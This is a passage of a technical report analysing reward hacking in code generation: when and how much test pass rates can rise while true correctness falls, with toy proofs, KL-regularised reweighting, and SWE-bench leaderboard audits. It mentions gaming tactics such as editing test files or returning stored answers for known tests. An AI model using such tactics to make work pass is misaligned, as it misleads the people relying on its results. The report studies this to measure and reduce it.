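The lookup table C has the same values as B. No pair of rows contains a reversal, because A and B tie on the pass rate, B and D tie on correctness, and A scores higher than D on both. The same is true of any pair of programs when F is empty. A reversal would have to replace a failing program with a passing one that is less correct, but when F is empty every failing program is wrong, so no passing program can be less correct.

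If the faulty test that expects true for 1900 replaces the test for 2000, A fails the new suite and B passes. "Always A" then has a pass rate of 0 and a correctness of 1, while "always B" has a pass rate of 1 and a correctness of 0, so switching from A to B is a reversal. If the suite made only the opposite error, rejecting some correct programs but accepting no wrong ones, the possible pairs of pass rate and correctness would be (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which again contain no reversal. So with one prompt and one fixed program, hackability requires both kinds of error. Repository tasks can meet this condition, because their tests often reject correct patches as well as accept wrong ones.

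Although R is unhackable with respect to c here, it is not a simplification of c. A simplification would have to give equal rewards to B and D, which are both wrong, but R is 1 for B and 0 for D. R is not a refinement of c either, because a refinement would have to separate A from B, and R is 1 for both. But R and c are both simplifications of their sum, R + c, which is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for D. Skalse and colleagues point out that two simplifications of the same reward are always unhackable. If R ranks one policy strictly above another, so does the sum, and then c cannot rank them in the opposite order.

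Replacing A with B leaves the pass rate at 1 but lowers correctness from 1 to 0, the largest possible loss. The definition doesn't count this as hacking because it requires the proxy to strictly increase, and here the pass rate is unchanged. "Unhackable" therefore means that a higher pass rate never comes with lower correctness, but correctness can still fall to 0 while the pass rate stays the same.

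A definition by Laidlaw and colleagues can count this loss as hacking. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy correlated with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than a chosen reference policy. Suppose the reference is the original leap-year policy, which has a correctness of 0.30 and a correlation of about 0.65 between R and c over its programs. "Always B" and "always A" both maximise the pass rate, but "always B" has a correctness of 0, which counts as hacking, while "always A" has a correctness of 1. For a one-sided suite, the definition's verdict therefore depends on which of the many best-scoring policies training is specified to reach.

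### Policies that sample

Suppose one policy writes A or D with probability 0.5 each, and another writes A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6.

| Policy | Pass rate | Correctness | p_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.5, D 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A 0.4, B 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Moving from the upper row to the lower one doubles the pass rate but reduces correctness, so the pair is hackable, this time without the suite rejecting any correct program.

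Each policy that mixes A, B and D corresponds to a point on a graph with the pass rate J_R on the horizontal axis and correctness J_c on the vertical axis. A policy that writes A with probability a and B with probability b has pass rate a + b and correctness a, so its correctness never exceeds its pass rate. Every point (x, y) with 0 ≤ y ≤ x ≤ 1 is reachable by writing A with probability y, B with probability x − y and D with probability 1 − x. These points form a triangle with corners at (0, 0) for "always D", (1, 0) for "always B" and (1, 1) for "always A".

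The sloping side, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), contains the policies that never write an accepted error. The vertical distance from that side down to a policy's point is p_H. A reversal is a move to the right and down, which is possible from every point in the triangle except those on the bottom side, where correctness is already 0, and the right side, where the pass rate is already 1.

Lines of equal pass rate are vertical in the triangle and lines of equal correctness are horizontal, so they cross at every interior point. If the model could not write accepted errors, the triangle would shrink to its sloping side, where the two rewards are equivalent. If it could not write correct programs, only the bottom side would remain and c would be trivial. If it could not write failing programs, only the right side would remain and R would be trivial. So when F is empty and the policy can mix its programs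 freely, a single prompt gives a hackable pair exactly when G, H and N each contain at least one program, which agrees with Theorem 1.

Skalse and colleagues also have a shorter argument for policies that can be mixed freely, which gives a reversal directly. "Always A" is the best policy on both rewards, and "always D" is the worst on both. "Always B" has the same pass rate as "always A" and the same correctness as "always D". Any mixture of A and D that includes some of each therefore has a lower pass rate than B but higher correctness. With equal shares, the mixture has a pass rate of 0.5 and a correctness of 0.5, compared with 1 and 0 for B.

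Skalse and colleagues prove that Theorem 1 still applies if we consider only policies close to the highest possible pass rate, or only policies that nearly always write the same program. These are the kinds of policies a good training algorithm would produce. One example shows this for the leap-year suite. A policy that writes A with probability 0.99 and D with probability 0.01 has a pass rate and a correctness of 0.99. "Always B" has a pass rate of 1 and a correctness of 0. Both policies are within 0.01 of the best pass rate, and both write one program at least 99% of the time. A and B tied as fixed programs, but the 1% chance of writing D gives the first policy a lower pass rate than "always B", even though it is far more often correct.

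Theorem 1 does not strictly cover the policies that a particular neural network can represent. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible programs, so the set of policies it can represent contains no open subset of the set of all policies. Skalse and colleagues show that infinite sets without an open subset sometimes allow unhackable pairs of rewards and sometimes do not. For example, the two rewards are unhackable on the set that contains "always A" and every mixture of B and D, since A is at least as good as every mixture on both rewards and all the mixtures have a correctness of 0. But the rewards are hackable on any set with two policies that they rank in opposite orders. This happens if a network can represent one policy that usually solves the task but sometimes fails the tests, and another that always passes but is correct less often.

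Because valid tests never reject a correct program, correctness cannot exceed the pass rate, so no policy lies above the triangle's sloping side. This rules out policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. Skalse and colleagues consider such policies much less worrying than the opposite, because training on the proxy is unlikely to discover complex behaviour that the proxy does not reward. The kind they find more worrying remains possible, including the corner at (1, 0), where every program passes and none is correct.

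### Many prompts

Training uses many prompts, and with more than one, even fixed programs can produce a reversal. Suppose there are n prompts with equal weight, F is empty, each policy writes one fixed program per prompt, and on every prompt a policy could write a correct program or a rejected one. Then the pair is hackable exactly when, on at least two prompts, the suite accepts some wrong program.

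Two such prompts are enough. Suppose one policy writes a correct program on the first prompt and a rejected program on the second, while another policy writes accepted errors on both. Both policies write rejected programs everywhere else. From the first policy to the second, the number of passing programs rises from 1 to 2, while the number of correct programs falls from 1 to 0. For example, the prompts could be the leap-year prompt and a sorting prompt whose only test checks that the output is in ascending order. A policy that writes A and a sorting function that returns its input unsorted passes only on the leap-year prompt, where it is also correct. A policy that writes B and a function that always returns an empty list passes on both prompts and is correct on neither.

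For the other direction, suppose at most one prompt has accepted errors. Then for any policy the number of passing programs exceeds the number of correct ones by at most 1. If policy π′ passes on more prompts than π, it passes on at least one more, because these are whole numbers. So

correct(π′) ≥ passes(π′) − 1 ≥ passes(π) ≥ correct(π),

and correctness has not fallen. No reversal exists, which completes the proof.

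The same arithmetic applies to the example that Skalse and colleagues use to introduce their definition. A robot can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy overlooks one room, the pair of rewards is unhackable, because that room can cancel a lead of one on the proxy but cannot reverse it. In the same way, one accepted error can cancel a lead of one passing program but cannot reverse it. If the proxy overlooks two rooms, the pair is hackable, because the proxy prefers cleaning the one remaining room to cleaning both overlooked ones, while the owner prefers the opposite.

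The threshold of two depends on the equal weights. With unequal weights, one prompt with accepted errors can produce a reversal. Suppose the leap-year prompt has weight 0.7 and a second prompt, without accepted errors, has weight 0.3. A policy that writes A on the leap-year prompt and fails on the other has a pass rate and a correctness of 0.7. A policy that writes B on the leap-year prompt and a correct program on the other has a pass rate of 1.0 but a correctness of 0.3.

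More generally, if only one prompt has accepted errors and its weight is w, the pair is hackable exactly when there are two sets of other prompts whose total weights differ by more than 0 and less than w. Solving the heavier set instead of the lighter one raises the pass rate by the difference, while replacing the correct program on the flawed prompt with an accepted error lowers correctness by w. The flawed prompt need not be the heaviest. Suppose w = 0.2 and two other prompts have weights 0.35 and 0.45. A policy that is correct on the flawed prompt and the 0.35 prompt, and fails on the 0.45 prompt, has a pass rate and a correctness of 0.55. A policy that writes an accepted error on the flawed prompt, fails on the 0.35 prompt and is correct on the 0.45 prompt has a pass rate of 0.65 and a correctness of 0.45. If all prompts have equal weights, no two sets meet the condition, because every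 difference is a multiple of w. This protection can fail when a training set repeats some prompts more often than others, and it does not apply to policies that sample.

### How much correctness a reversal can cost

Since nearly every incomplete suite is hackable for policies that sample, it is more useful to ask how large a reversal can be. The identity p − J_c = p_H gives an answer. Suppose a reversal takes the pass rate from p to p′, correctness from J_c to J_c′ and the probability of an accepted error from p_H to p_H′. Subtracting the identity for the old policy from the identity for the new one gives

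p_H′ − p_H = (p′ − p) + (J_c − J_c′).

The rise in accepted errors (p_H) equals the rise in the pass rate plus the fall in correctness. In a reversal the pass rate rises, so correctness falls by less than p_H rises. In the example above, p_H rose by 0.6, the pass rate rose by 0.5, and correctness fell by 0.1.

If p_H is at most ε for every policy in a set, it can rise by at most ε, so any reversal within the set lowers correctness by less than ε. The bound also covers most of the cases the strict definition ignores. When the pass rate stays the same, correctness falls by exactly as much as p_H rises, which is at most ε.

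Skalse and colleagues suggest such a relaxation, in which a pair of policies counts as evidence of hacking only if their true rewards differ by more than some ε. By that standard, R and c are unhackable on any set of policies where p_H never exceeds ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a related relaxation for learned models, in which both the proxy gap and the true-reward gap must exceed ε. Its proof adds the two gaps. If a proxy can err by up to ε in either direction, the sum can reach 2ε, because one policy's error may be −ε and the other's +ε. If the error is one-sided, the sum is at most ε, so the worst loss is half as large for the same maximum error.

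The bound depends on a limit on p_H, which applies to the policies rather than the suite. If a model can write at least one wrong program that the suite accepts for each prompt, a policy that always writes such programs has a p_H of 1. Auditors found that 4.4% of accepted programs on AtCoder were wrong. p_H is this share times the pass rate, so if no policy in a set had a larger share, p_H would never exceed 0.044, and any reversal within the set would lower the rate of correct programs by less than 4.4 percentage points. But human contestants wrote those programs, the 4.4% is a minimum, and nothing keeps a policy in training within such a set.

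### When correctness comes in degrees

The argument for a single fixed program works because the true reward has only two values. Real tasks often allow partial success, and then a proxy that never falls below the true reward can still rise when the true reward falls. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the true reward is the fraction of them that a program meets. One program meets five requirements and passes half of the tests. Another returns stored answers for the test inputs, meets only two requirements and passes every test.

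| Program | True reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|
| meets five requirements | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| returns stored answers | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The test reward is at least as high as the true reward for both programs, yet it is higher for the worse one. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable, even with one prompt and one fixed program per policy. When c is 0 or 1 and all the tests are valid, a program that scores below the maximum must be wrong, so no program can have a lower true reward. Here the lower-scoring program has a true reward above the minimum, so a program that scores higher on the tests can be worse.

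An all-or-nothing test reward does not solve this problem. It would still give 1 to the program with stored answers. It would also give 0 to the program that meets five requirements, which is below that program's true value, so the error would no longer be one-sided.

The size of a reversal is still bounded. If the test reward exceeds the true reward by between 0 and ε for every program, the same subtraction shows that every reversal loses less than ε of true reward. In the table, the excess rises from 0 to 0.8, the sum of the 0.5 rise in test reward and the 0.3 loss of true reward.

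Reversals can also occur when the proxy gives partial credit and the true reward doesn't, even if no wrong program earns full marks. Suppose correctness is 0 or 1 and the proxy reward is the fraction of tests passed. On two prompts, a policy that writes one correct program and one that fails every test has an average reward and an average correctness of 0.5. A policy that writes two wrong programs, each passing two tests out of three, has an average reward of about 0.67 and a correctness of 0. With all-or-nothing rewards, the second policy's average reward would be 0 and the reversal would disappear.

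### Reversals on leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks a finite set of policies by a proxy. On SWE-bench, each coding agent submits one patch per task and all tasks count equally, so the leaderboard matches the case of many prompts with one fixed program each. If researchers strengthen the suite with valid tests, the new pass rates are at least as close to the true rates of correctness as the old ones. If two agents then swap places, that is evidence that the original suite was hackable on this set of agents.

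Researchers began strengthening language model benchmarks in this way before the repository benchmarks appeared. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which used language models and mutation to generate many more test inputs for HumanEval, a benchmark of individual functions. The larger suite exposed a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had accepted.

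In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did the same for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench with 300 tasks. A language model wrote new tests, and whenever an agent's patch and the human fix behaved differently on them, two of the researchers reviewed the case. They also repaired the parser, the software that reads test results from the log. The original parser sometimes read a descriptive message as the name of a test, which left some tests unchecked. With both changes, 18 of the 44 agents on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of the 45 on the Verified leaderboard changed rank. The added tests alone exposed 92 of the 169 wrong patches found on Verified, and the parser repair accounted for most of the rest.

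The later SWE-ABS audit by Yu and colleagues reordered the leaderboard more than the earlier audit did. The table shows pairs of agents from both audits, with the percentage of tasks each agent solved. All pairs are from SWE-bench Verified except Gru and Isoform, which are from Lite.

| Agents | New tests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer; devlo | UTBoost | 55.0; 54.2 | 53.6; 53.6 | a lead becomes a tie |
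| Gru; Isoform | UTBoost | 35.67; 35.00 | 33.00; 33.33 | reversal |
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code; live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | SWE-ABS | 78.8; 77.4 | 62.2; 65.4 | reversal |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev; EPAM AI/Run | SWE-ABS | 76.8; 76.8 | 61.2; 63.8 | a tie becomes a gap |

The SWE-ABS tests reversed the order of the top two agents, TRAE and live-SWE-agent. TRAE went from 394 tasks passed to 311, and live-SWE-agent from 387 to 327. TRAE lost 83 patches and live-SWE-agent lost 60. The difference of 23 is TRAE's old lead of 7 tasks plus its new deficit of 16, as the identity requires. One patch that TRAE lost was for a Django task that required a program to convert a database password to text. The original test used only passwords that were already text, and 25 wrong patches from various agents passed it. The EPAM and Atlassian agents had equal original pass rates, so the stronger tests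 did not reverse their order, but they put the agents 13 tasks apart. The strict definition ignores this loss.

These reversals depend on the new tests being valid. When Yu and colleagues left out the new tests for the 53 tasks where those tests had needed corrections, the average agent's score fell by 11.2 points, compared with 14.6 with the corrected tests included, and 25 of the 30 agents still changed rank. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.86 (1 means identical orders), compared with 0.82 with the corrected tests. The swap at the top would be undone only if tests had wrongly rejected at least 16 more correct patches from TRAE than from live-SWE-agent.

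The number of agents that change rank is a poor measure of how unreliable the old tests were, because the agents' scores are so close together. When Yu and colleagues applied the older UTBoost tests to the same 30 agents, the average score fell by only 0.7 points, yet 24 agents changed rank. The correlation between the rankings before and after was 0.98. The top two agents kept their places and swapped only under the stronger tests.

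Small differences may also be due to chance. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard can no longer rank its top entries. Suppose two equally able agents get different results on 80 of the 500 tasks. Each of those tasks is equally likely to favour either agent, so the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of √80, or about 9 tasks. TRAE originally led by 7. The SWE-ABS reversal therefore describes the patches the two agents submitted, and is weaker evidence about which agent would do better on new tasks.

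Correcting the opposite error, where tests reject correct programs, can also change the rankings. *Coding Agents Have Converged* cites an audit that found quality problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. Removing those tasks changed the rankings and raised the average score on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%, whereas the stronger tests lowered scores. The average may have risen because many of the removed tasks had rejected correct patches, or because they were harder.

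## Does choosing more strictly by test results make the chosen programs less correct?

Choosing programs more strictly by their test results raises correctness or leaves it unchanged, provided that the tests reject no correct program and that only the test result affects the choice. Stricter selection does not, however, remove the incorrect programs that pass the tests. For nearly every incomplete suite, some other change of policy would raise the pass rate and lower correctness.

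The calculations below treat optimisation as reweighting. We start from a fixed base policy, multiply each program's probability by a weight that depends only on its test reward, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Choosing more strictly means giving passing programs a larger weight relative to failing ones. Derivations without a named source are this report's own.

### Keeping the best of n programs

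In best-of-n selection, the model writes n programs for a prompt. The developer runs the tests on each and keeps a random passing program, or any program if none passes. The leap-year policy writes the correct program A with probability 0.30, the wrong programs B and C with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05, and the wrong program D with probability 0.50. Only D fails the tests, so all n programs fail with probability 0.5^n. Otherwise, the kept program is correct with probability 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The developer therefore keeps a correct program with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5^n).

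| n | Pass rate | Correctness | p_H | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.599 | 0.400 | 0.4 |

As selection gets stricter, correctness rises to 0.6 and stays there. Meanwhile, the probability of an accepted error, p_H, doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, so the pass rate overstates correctness by a growing amount.

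The random choice among passing programs matters. Suppose the developer instead keeps the shortest passing program, and B is shorter than A and C. With n = 10, the probability that at least one of the ten programs is B is 1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 0.80, and the developer keeps B whenever it appears. Correctness is then below 0.20, which is worse than taking the model's first attempt. The tests are the same, but length now determines which passing program is kept.

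### The filter baseline

When developers train a model on a reward, they often penalise it for moving far from its starting policy. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over programs written by the new policy, of the logarithm of each program's new probability divided by its old one. It is 0 if the two policies are the same and grows as they separate. As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, developers hope that a policy close to the starting one stays where the reward's errors are small.

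With a penalty of strength β, training aims to maximise the pass rate minus β times the KL divergence. Write π₀(y) for the base policy's probability of program y and π(y) for the new one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one program to another cannot help, so the quantity

R(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

must be the same for every program. It follows that π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β). Every passing program gets the same factor e^(1/β) relative to every failing one. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum.

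If β is about 0.455, the factor is 9. In the leap-year example, the weighted probabilities are 2.70 for A, 1.35 for B, 0.45 for C and 0.50 for D, which add up to 5. Dividing by 5 gives 0.54, 0.27, 0.09 and 0.10. The pass rate rises from 0.50 to 0.90 and correctness from 0.30 to 0.54. The accepted-error share stays at 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.4.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) states the general result as Proposition 1 and credits it to earlier work. The proposition assumes one-sided error and a base policy that gives every response some probability. On every prompt, the share of wrong responses among accepted ones is then the same at the KL-regularised optimum as in the base policy, however weak the KL penalty. This share also stays the same after any number of updates that multiply each response's probability by a function of its reward. This is the filter baseline, the prediction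 that optimisation raises the probability of passing programs without changing the proportions among them. On a single prompt, the predicted correctness is p′(1 − q), where p′ is the new pass rate and q is the share of wrong programs among those that pass under the base policy.

As the penalty shrinks to zero, the optimum approaches the base policy restricted to its passing programs, whose correctness is 0.6. Best-of-n has the same limit as n grows. It also reweights programs in this way, and when the base pass rate is one half, it multiplies the weight of passing programs relative to failing ones by 2^n − 1. The factor of 9 therefore falls between best-of-3, which gives 7, and best-of-4, which gives 15.

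Li and colleagues checked the proposition on 64 single-digit multiplications with 100 possible two-digit answers, a task small enough to list every possible response. The share at the optimum matched the base model's to within one part in a hundred million. The theorem implies this match, so the check mainly shows that their code is correct. They use the baseline as a null model, and results from ordinary gradient training on the same task fall both above and below it.

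The baseline holds q fixed on each prompt, but q across prompts can still change. In the earlier example of two equally frequent prompts, the policy passes 90% of the time on one, always with correct programs, and 10% of the time on the other, always with wrong programs. Across both prompts, q is 0.1 and correctness is 0.45. Perfect filtering makes the policy pass every time on both, which raises q to 0.5 and correctness to 0.50. The mix of passing programs on each prompt stays the same, but q across prompts rises because filtering gives more weight to the prompt on which the policy seldom passed.

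Li and colleagues show that this drift equals minus the covariance, across prompts, between the pass rate and the share of wrong programs among passing ones, divided by the average pass rate. In the example the covariance is 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.20, so the rise is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4. If a policy passes least often on the prompts where its passing programs are most often wrong, as is plausible for hard prompts, filtering alone raises the pooled share. In their environment the drift was 0.057. A researcher who sees q rise across a training set therefore cannot conclude that training has favoured accepted errors over correct programs.

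### When reweighting raises correctness

The calculation extends to suites that also reject some correct programs. Reweighting changes how often the chosen program passes, but not the mix within the passing programs or within the failing ones. If the new pass rate is p′, the new correctness is

J_c′ = p′ × p_G / p + (1 − p′) × p_F / (1 − p).

This is a straight line in p′. Correctness rises with the pass rate exactly when a passing program is more likely to be correct than a failing one, that is, when p_G / p > p_F / (1 − p). Multiplying out, with p = p_G + p_H and 1 − p = p_N + p_F, and cancelling the term p_G·p_F on both sides leaves

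p_G·p_N > p_H·p_F.

With one-sided error, p_F is 0, so the right side is 0 and the left side cannot be less. Reweighting therefore never lowers correctness. It leaves correctness unchanged only if the base policy writes no correct programs or no programs that fail the tests. Otherwise, correctness rises by 1 − q (0.6 in the leap-year example) for each unit of pass rate gained.

Wrongly rejected programs can reverse the result. Suppose p_G = 0.1, p_F = 0.3, p_H = 0.2 and p_N = 0.4, so the base policy is correct 40% of the time. The suite passes a quarter of the correct programs but a third of the wrong ones. Filtering lowers correctness because p_G·p_N = 0.04 is less than p_H·p_F = 0.06. Keeping only passing programs gives a correctness of 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33, while keeping only failing programs gives 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43.

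A suite can reject most correct programs and still be useful for filtering. In the invented example based on the pylint task, where the tests import a function name that the task never mentions, p_G was 0.10, p_F 0.50, p_H 0.05 and p_N 0.35. The suite rejects five in six correct patches and seven in eight wrong ones, so keeping only passing patches raises the share of correct patches from 0.60 to 0.67. If p_H were 0.08 and p_N 0.32, the same step would lower it to 0.56, so with such tests a small change in the rate of accepted errors can determine whether selection helps.

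The guarantee for one-sided suites also requires the developer to choose separately on each prompt. Suppose, as in the earlier reversal, that a model has produced two sets of answers to two prompts. One set has a correct program for the first prompt and a failing program for the second, and the other has two accepted errors. Picking a set at random gives an average correctness of 0.25, while keeping the set with more passes gives 0. Choosing prompt by prompt leaves the average at 0.25, because a correct program ties with an accepted error on the first prompt and only an accepted error passes on the second. The guarantee does not cover comparing several trained models and releasing the one with the highest pass rate, because that is a choice between whole sets.

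### Partial credit

The guarantee still holds when the reward is the fraction of tests a program passes, provided correct programs get the maximum reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, every correct program gets 1, and the weight w(r) never decreases as the reward r rises. The new correctness is J_c × w(1) divided by the average weight over the base policy. Since no weight exceeds w(1), the average can't exceed it either, so the new correctness is at least J_c.

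However, correctness rises more slowly with partial credit. Program D passes two of the three leap-year tests, so at the penalty strength that gave a factor of 9 before, it now gets a weight of 9^(2/3) ≈ 4.3, and correctness reaches 0.41 instead of 0.54. Partial credit allowed a reversal when we compared arbitrary policies on two prompts, but reweighting on each prompt does not produce one.

A bonus for something other than correctness can violate the condition. Suppose a program gets 1 for passing plus 0.5 for being very short, and only B and D are short enough. The rewards are 1 for A and C, 1.5 for B and 0.5 for D. Let w be the weight for a reward of 1, so B gets weight w^1.5 and D gets w^0.5.

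| w | Weighted A | Weighted B | Weighted C | Weighted D | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 30 | 150 | 5 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 150,000 | 500 | 50 | 0.02 |

Correctness first rises because A gains on D, then collapses because B gains on A. The reward is at least c for every program, so it still errs only upwards. Reweighting avoids this collapse when no wrong program scores higher than a correct one.

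A reward that errs only upward gives little protection against reward hacking in longer tasks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* calls a proxy reward overly optimistic if it is at least as high as the true reward at every step, and says that most examples in a well-known collection of reward hacking cases involve such rewards. For example, an agent in a racing game scores more by looping through checkpoints than by finishing the course, so the best behaviour does not get the highest score.

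### Where this fits among accounts of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, selecting by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In the extremal variant, the relation between measure and goal changes at extreme values of the measure. In the causal variant, someone raises the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. In the adversarial variant, other agents exploit the measure for their own ends.

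Filtering by an incomplete suite shows the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Selection keeps wrong programs that pass along with correct ones, so correctness rises only to 0.6 instead of 1. A pass is the highest possible reward, so there are no more extreme values to select for. A model that edits the test file would be an example of the causal variant, and a lookup table written to get round known tests is close to the adversarial one. Reweighting can make such programs more common if the base policy already writes them, but only by the same factor as the correct ones.

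Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify outcomes instead of mechanisms. They model optimisation by keeping only the cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold towards the proxy's maximum. For a test reward, every threshold from 0 up to (but not including) 1 keeps exactly the passing programs, so the expected goal is 1 − q.

| Case | What happens as the threshold rises | One-sided suite |
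|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | the proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the expected goal reaches its maximum | no exact counterpart |
| Benign | the correlation fades, but the expected goal reaches its maximum | closest to q = 0 |
| Weak | the expected goal stays below its maximum | q above 0 |
| Strong | the expected goal falls to its minimum | q = 1 |

All passing programs have the same reward, so the correlation among them is undefined, and a suite with q = 0 doesn't exactly fit either of the upper two rows. A strong case arises only if every passing program is wrong. With one-sided error, the base policy's correctness must then have been 0 already, so it hasn't fallen. The classification compares the final value with the best and worst possible values, not with the starting value, so the leap-year suite, which doubled correctness, and the two-sided suite that cut it from 0.40 to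 0.33 are both weak cases.

In the best-known experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised a language model against a learned reward model and scored the results with a separate "gold standard" reward. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the gold-standard score rose at first and later declined, less steeply for larger reward models and for those with more training data. Unlike an all-or-nothing reward from valid tests, a learned reward model gives graded scores and can rate a bad answer above every good one, as the bonus for short code did.

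Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy as the true value plus an error. They trace the worst outcomes to heavy-tailed errors, whose probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that, with such errors, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and almost no KL divergence from the base, yet are no better than the base in true value. Rare, enormous errors can raise the average this much, since an error of one million on one answer in a thousand adds 1,000 to it. Under slightly stronger assumptions, selecting answers by a high threshold also fails to improve true value. Kwa and colleagues call this failure catastrophic Goodhart and say that a bounded reward prevents it.

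The error of a test reward is 0 or 1, so a rare accepted error adds at most its own probability to the pass rate. By Pinsker's inequality, changing the pass rate by δ also requires a KL divergence of at least 2δ². Going from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore requires at least 0.32, and the lowest divergence that reweighting the policy can achieve is 0.37. Bounding the error only prevents rare errors from adding a lot to the pass rate, and correctness can still fall in other ways. The short-code reward never exceeded 1.5, and correctness still fell almost to 0.

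Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation of why optimizing a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and expected reward is linear on it. Suppose training follows steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rise along the first straight stretch. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn, and the true reward may then fall. In small artificial environments such as grids and trees, with pairs of rewards drawn at random, they found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

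They do not work out tasks that end after one action, but their method applies directly. Steepest ascent adds the same amount of probability to every passing program and takes it equally from the failing ones. The path turns only when a failing program's probability reaches 0, and all passing programs continue to rise equally afterward. With F empty, correct programs are always among those that rise, so correctness never falls, even after a turn.

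Adding equal amounts of probability to the accepted programs changes their proportions. In the leap-year example, D's probability of 0.50 is split equally among A, B and C, which end at about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22. Correctness is then 0.47, below the filter baseline's 0.6, and q has risen from 0.4 to 0.53. If the suite accepted 1,000 wrong programs and one correct one, A would gain about 0.0005 from D, so the pass rate would go from 0.50 to 1 while correctness stayed at about 0.30. Steepest ascent in this sense adds the same amount to each accepted program however likely it was under the base policy, whereas reweighting preserves their relative probabilities. Neural network training follows neither path exactly.

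### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy because designers pick proxies that seem to work on familiar behaviour. The proxy therefore has to correlate with the true reward only on that behaviour. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on commuting time, and the two are correlated under ordinary driving. The optimised policy makes some cars block the motorway entrances so that the traffic already on the road moves faster, and the true reward drops from about −2,300 to −57,000.

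For a one-sided suite the correlation has a simple form. The covariance of R and c is the probability that both are 1 minus the product of their averages, which is p_G − p·p_G = p_G(1 − p). This cannot be negative, so the correlation is non-negative under every policy for which it is defined. Dividing the squared covariance by the two variances, p(1 − p) and p_G(1 − p_G), gives

ρ² = (p_G / p) × (1 − p) / (1 − p_G).

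For the leap-year policy this is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43, or ρ ≈ 0.65. (With two-sided error the covariance is p_G·p_N − p_H·p_F, so the rule for when reweighting helps is the same as asking whether the correlation is positive.)

Reweighting by a factor of 9 raises correctness from 0.30 to 0.54 but lowers ρ² to 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46 ≈ 0.13, less than a third of its old value. As the pass rate approaches 1, the correlation shrinks towards 0 because the few remaining failures carry little information. Laidlaw and colleagues describe reward hacking as a correlation that breaks down under optimisation. For a one-sided suite, a falling correlation is not a sign of hacking, and only a comparison of true rewards can show whether hacking has occurred.

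"Always A" and "always B" tie on the pass rate, so the earlier verdict on whether the leap-year suite is hackable depended on which one training reaches. The exact formula in the definition is stricter, because a proxy is hackable if even one proxy-optimal policy is worse than the base. "Always B" is such a policy, and by this formula nearly every incomplete suite is hackable. In training, a KL penalty, however small, breaks the tie in favour of a third proxy-optimal policy, the base policy restricted to passing programs. Its divergence from the base is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, compared with ln(1 / 0.15) ≈ 1.90 for "always B".

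### How far accepted errors can spread

A policy that stays close to the base cannot write many more accepted errors than the base does, even if it departs from the filter baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend measuring distance by the chi-squared divergence (χ²). If w(y) is the factor by which the new policy multiplies the base probability of program y, then χ² is the average of (w(y) − 1)² over programs drawn from the base policy. The reweighted leap-year policy multiplies passing programs by 1.8 and failing ones by 0.2, which gives χ² = 0.64. "Always B" has χ² = 1 / 0.15 − 1 ≈ 5.7. χ² penalises large factors much more heavily than KL divergence does.

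Let h be the base policy's probability of an accepted error, and let I be 1 for accepted errors and 0 for other programs. The new policy's probability of an accepted error is the base average of w × I. The base average of w is 1, so

p_H′ − h = base average of (w − 1)(I − h).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the averaged squares. The averaged squares here are χ² and h(1 − h), the variance of I. Together with the identity J_R − J_c = p_H, this gives

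J_c ≥ J_R − h − √(χ²·h(1 − h)).

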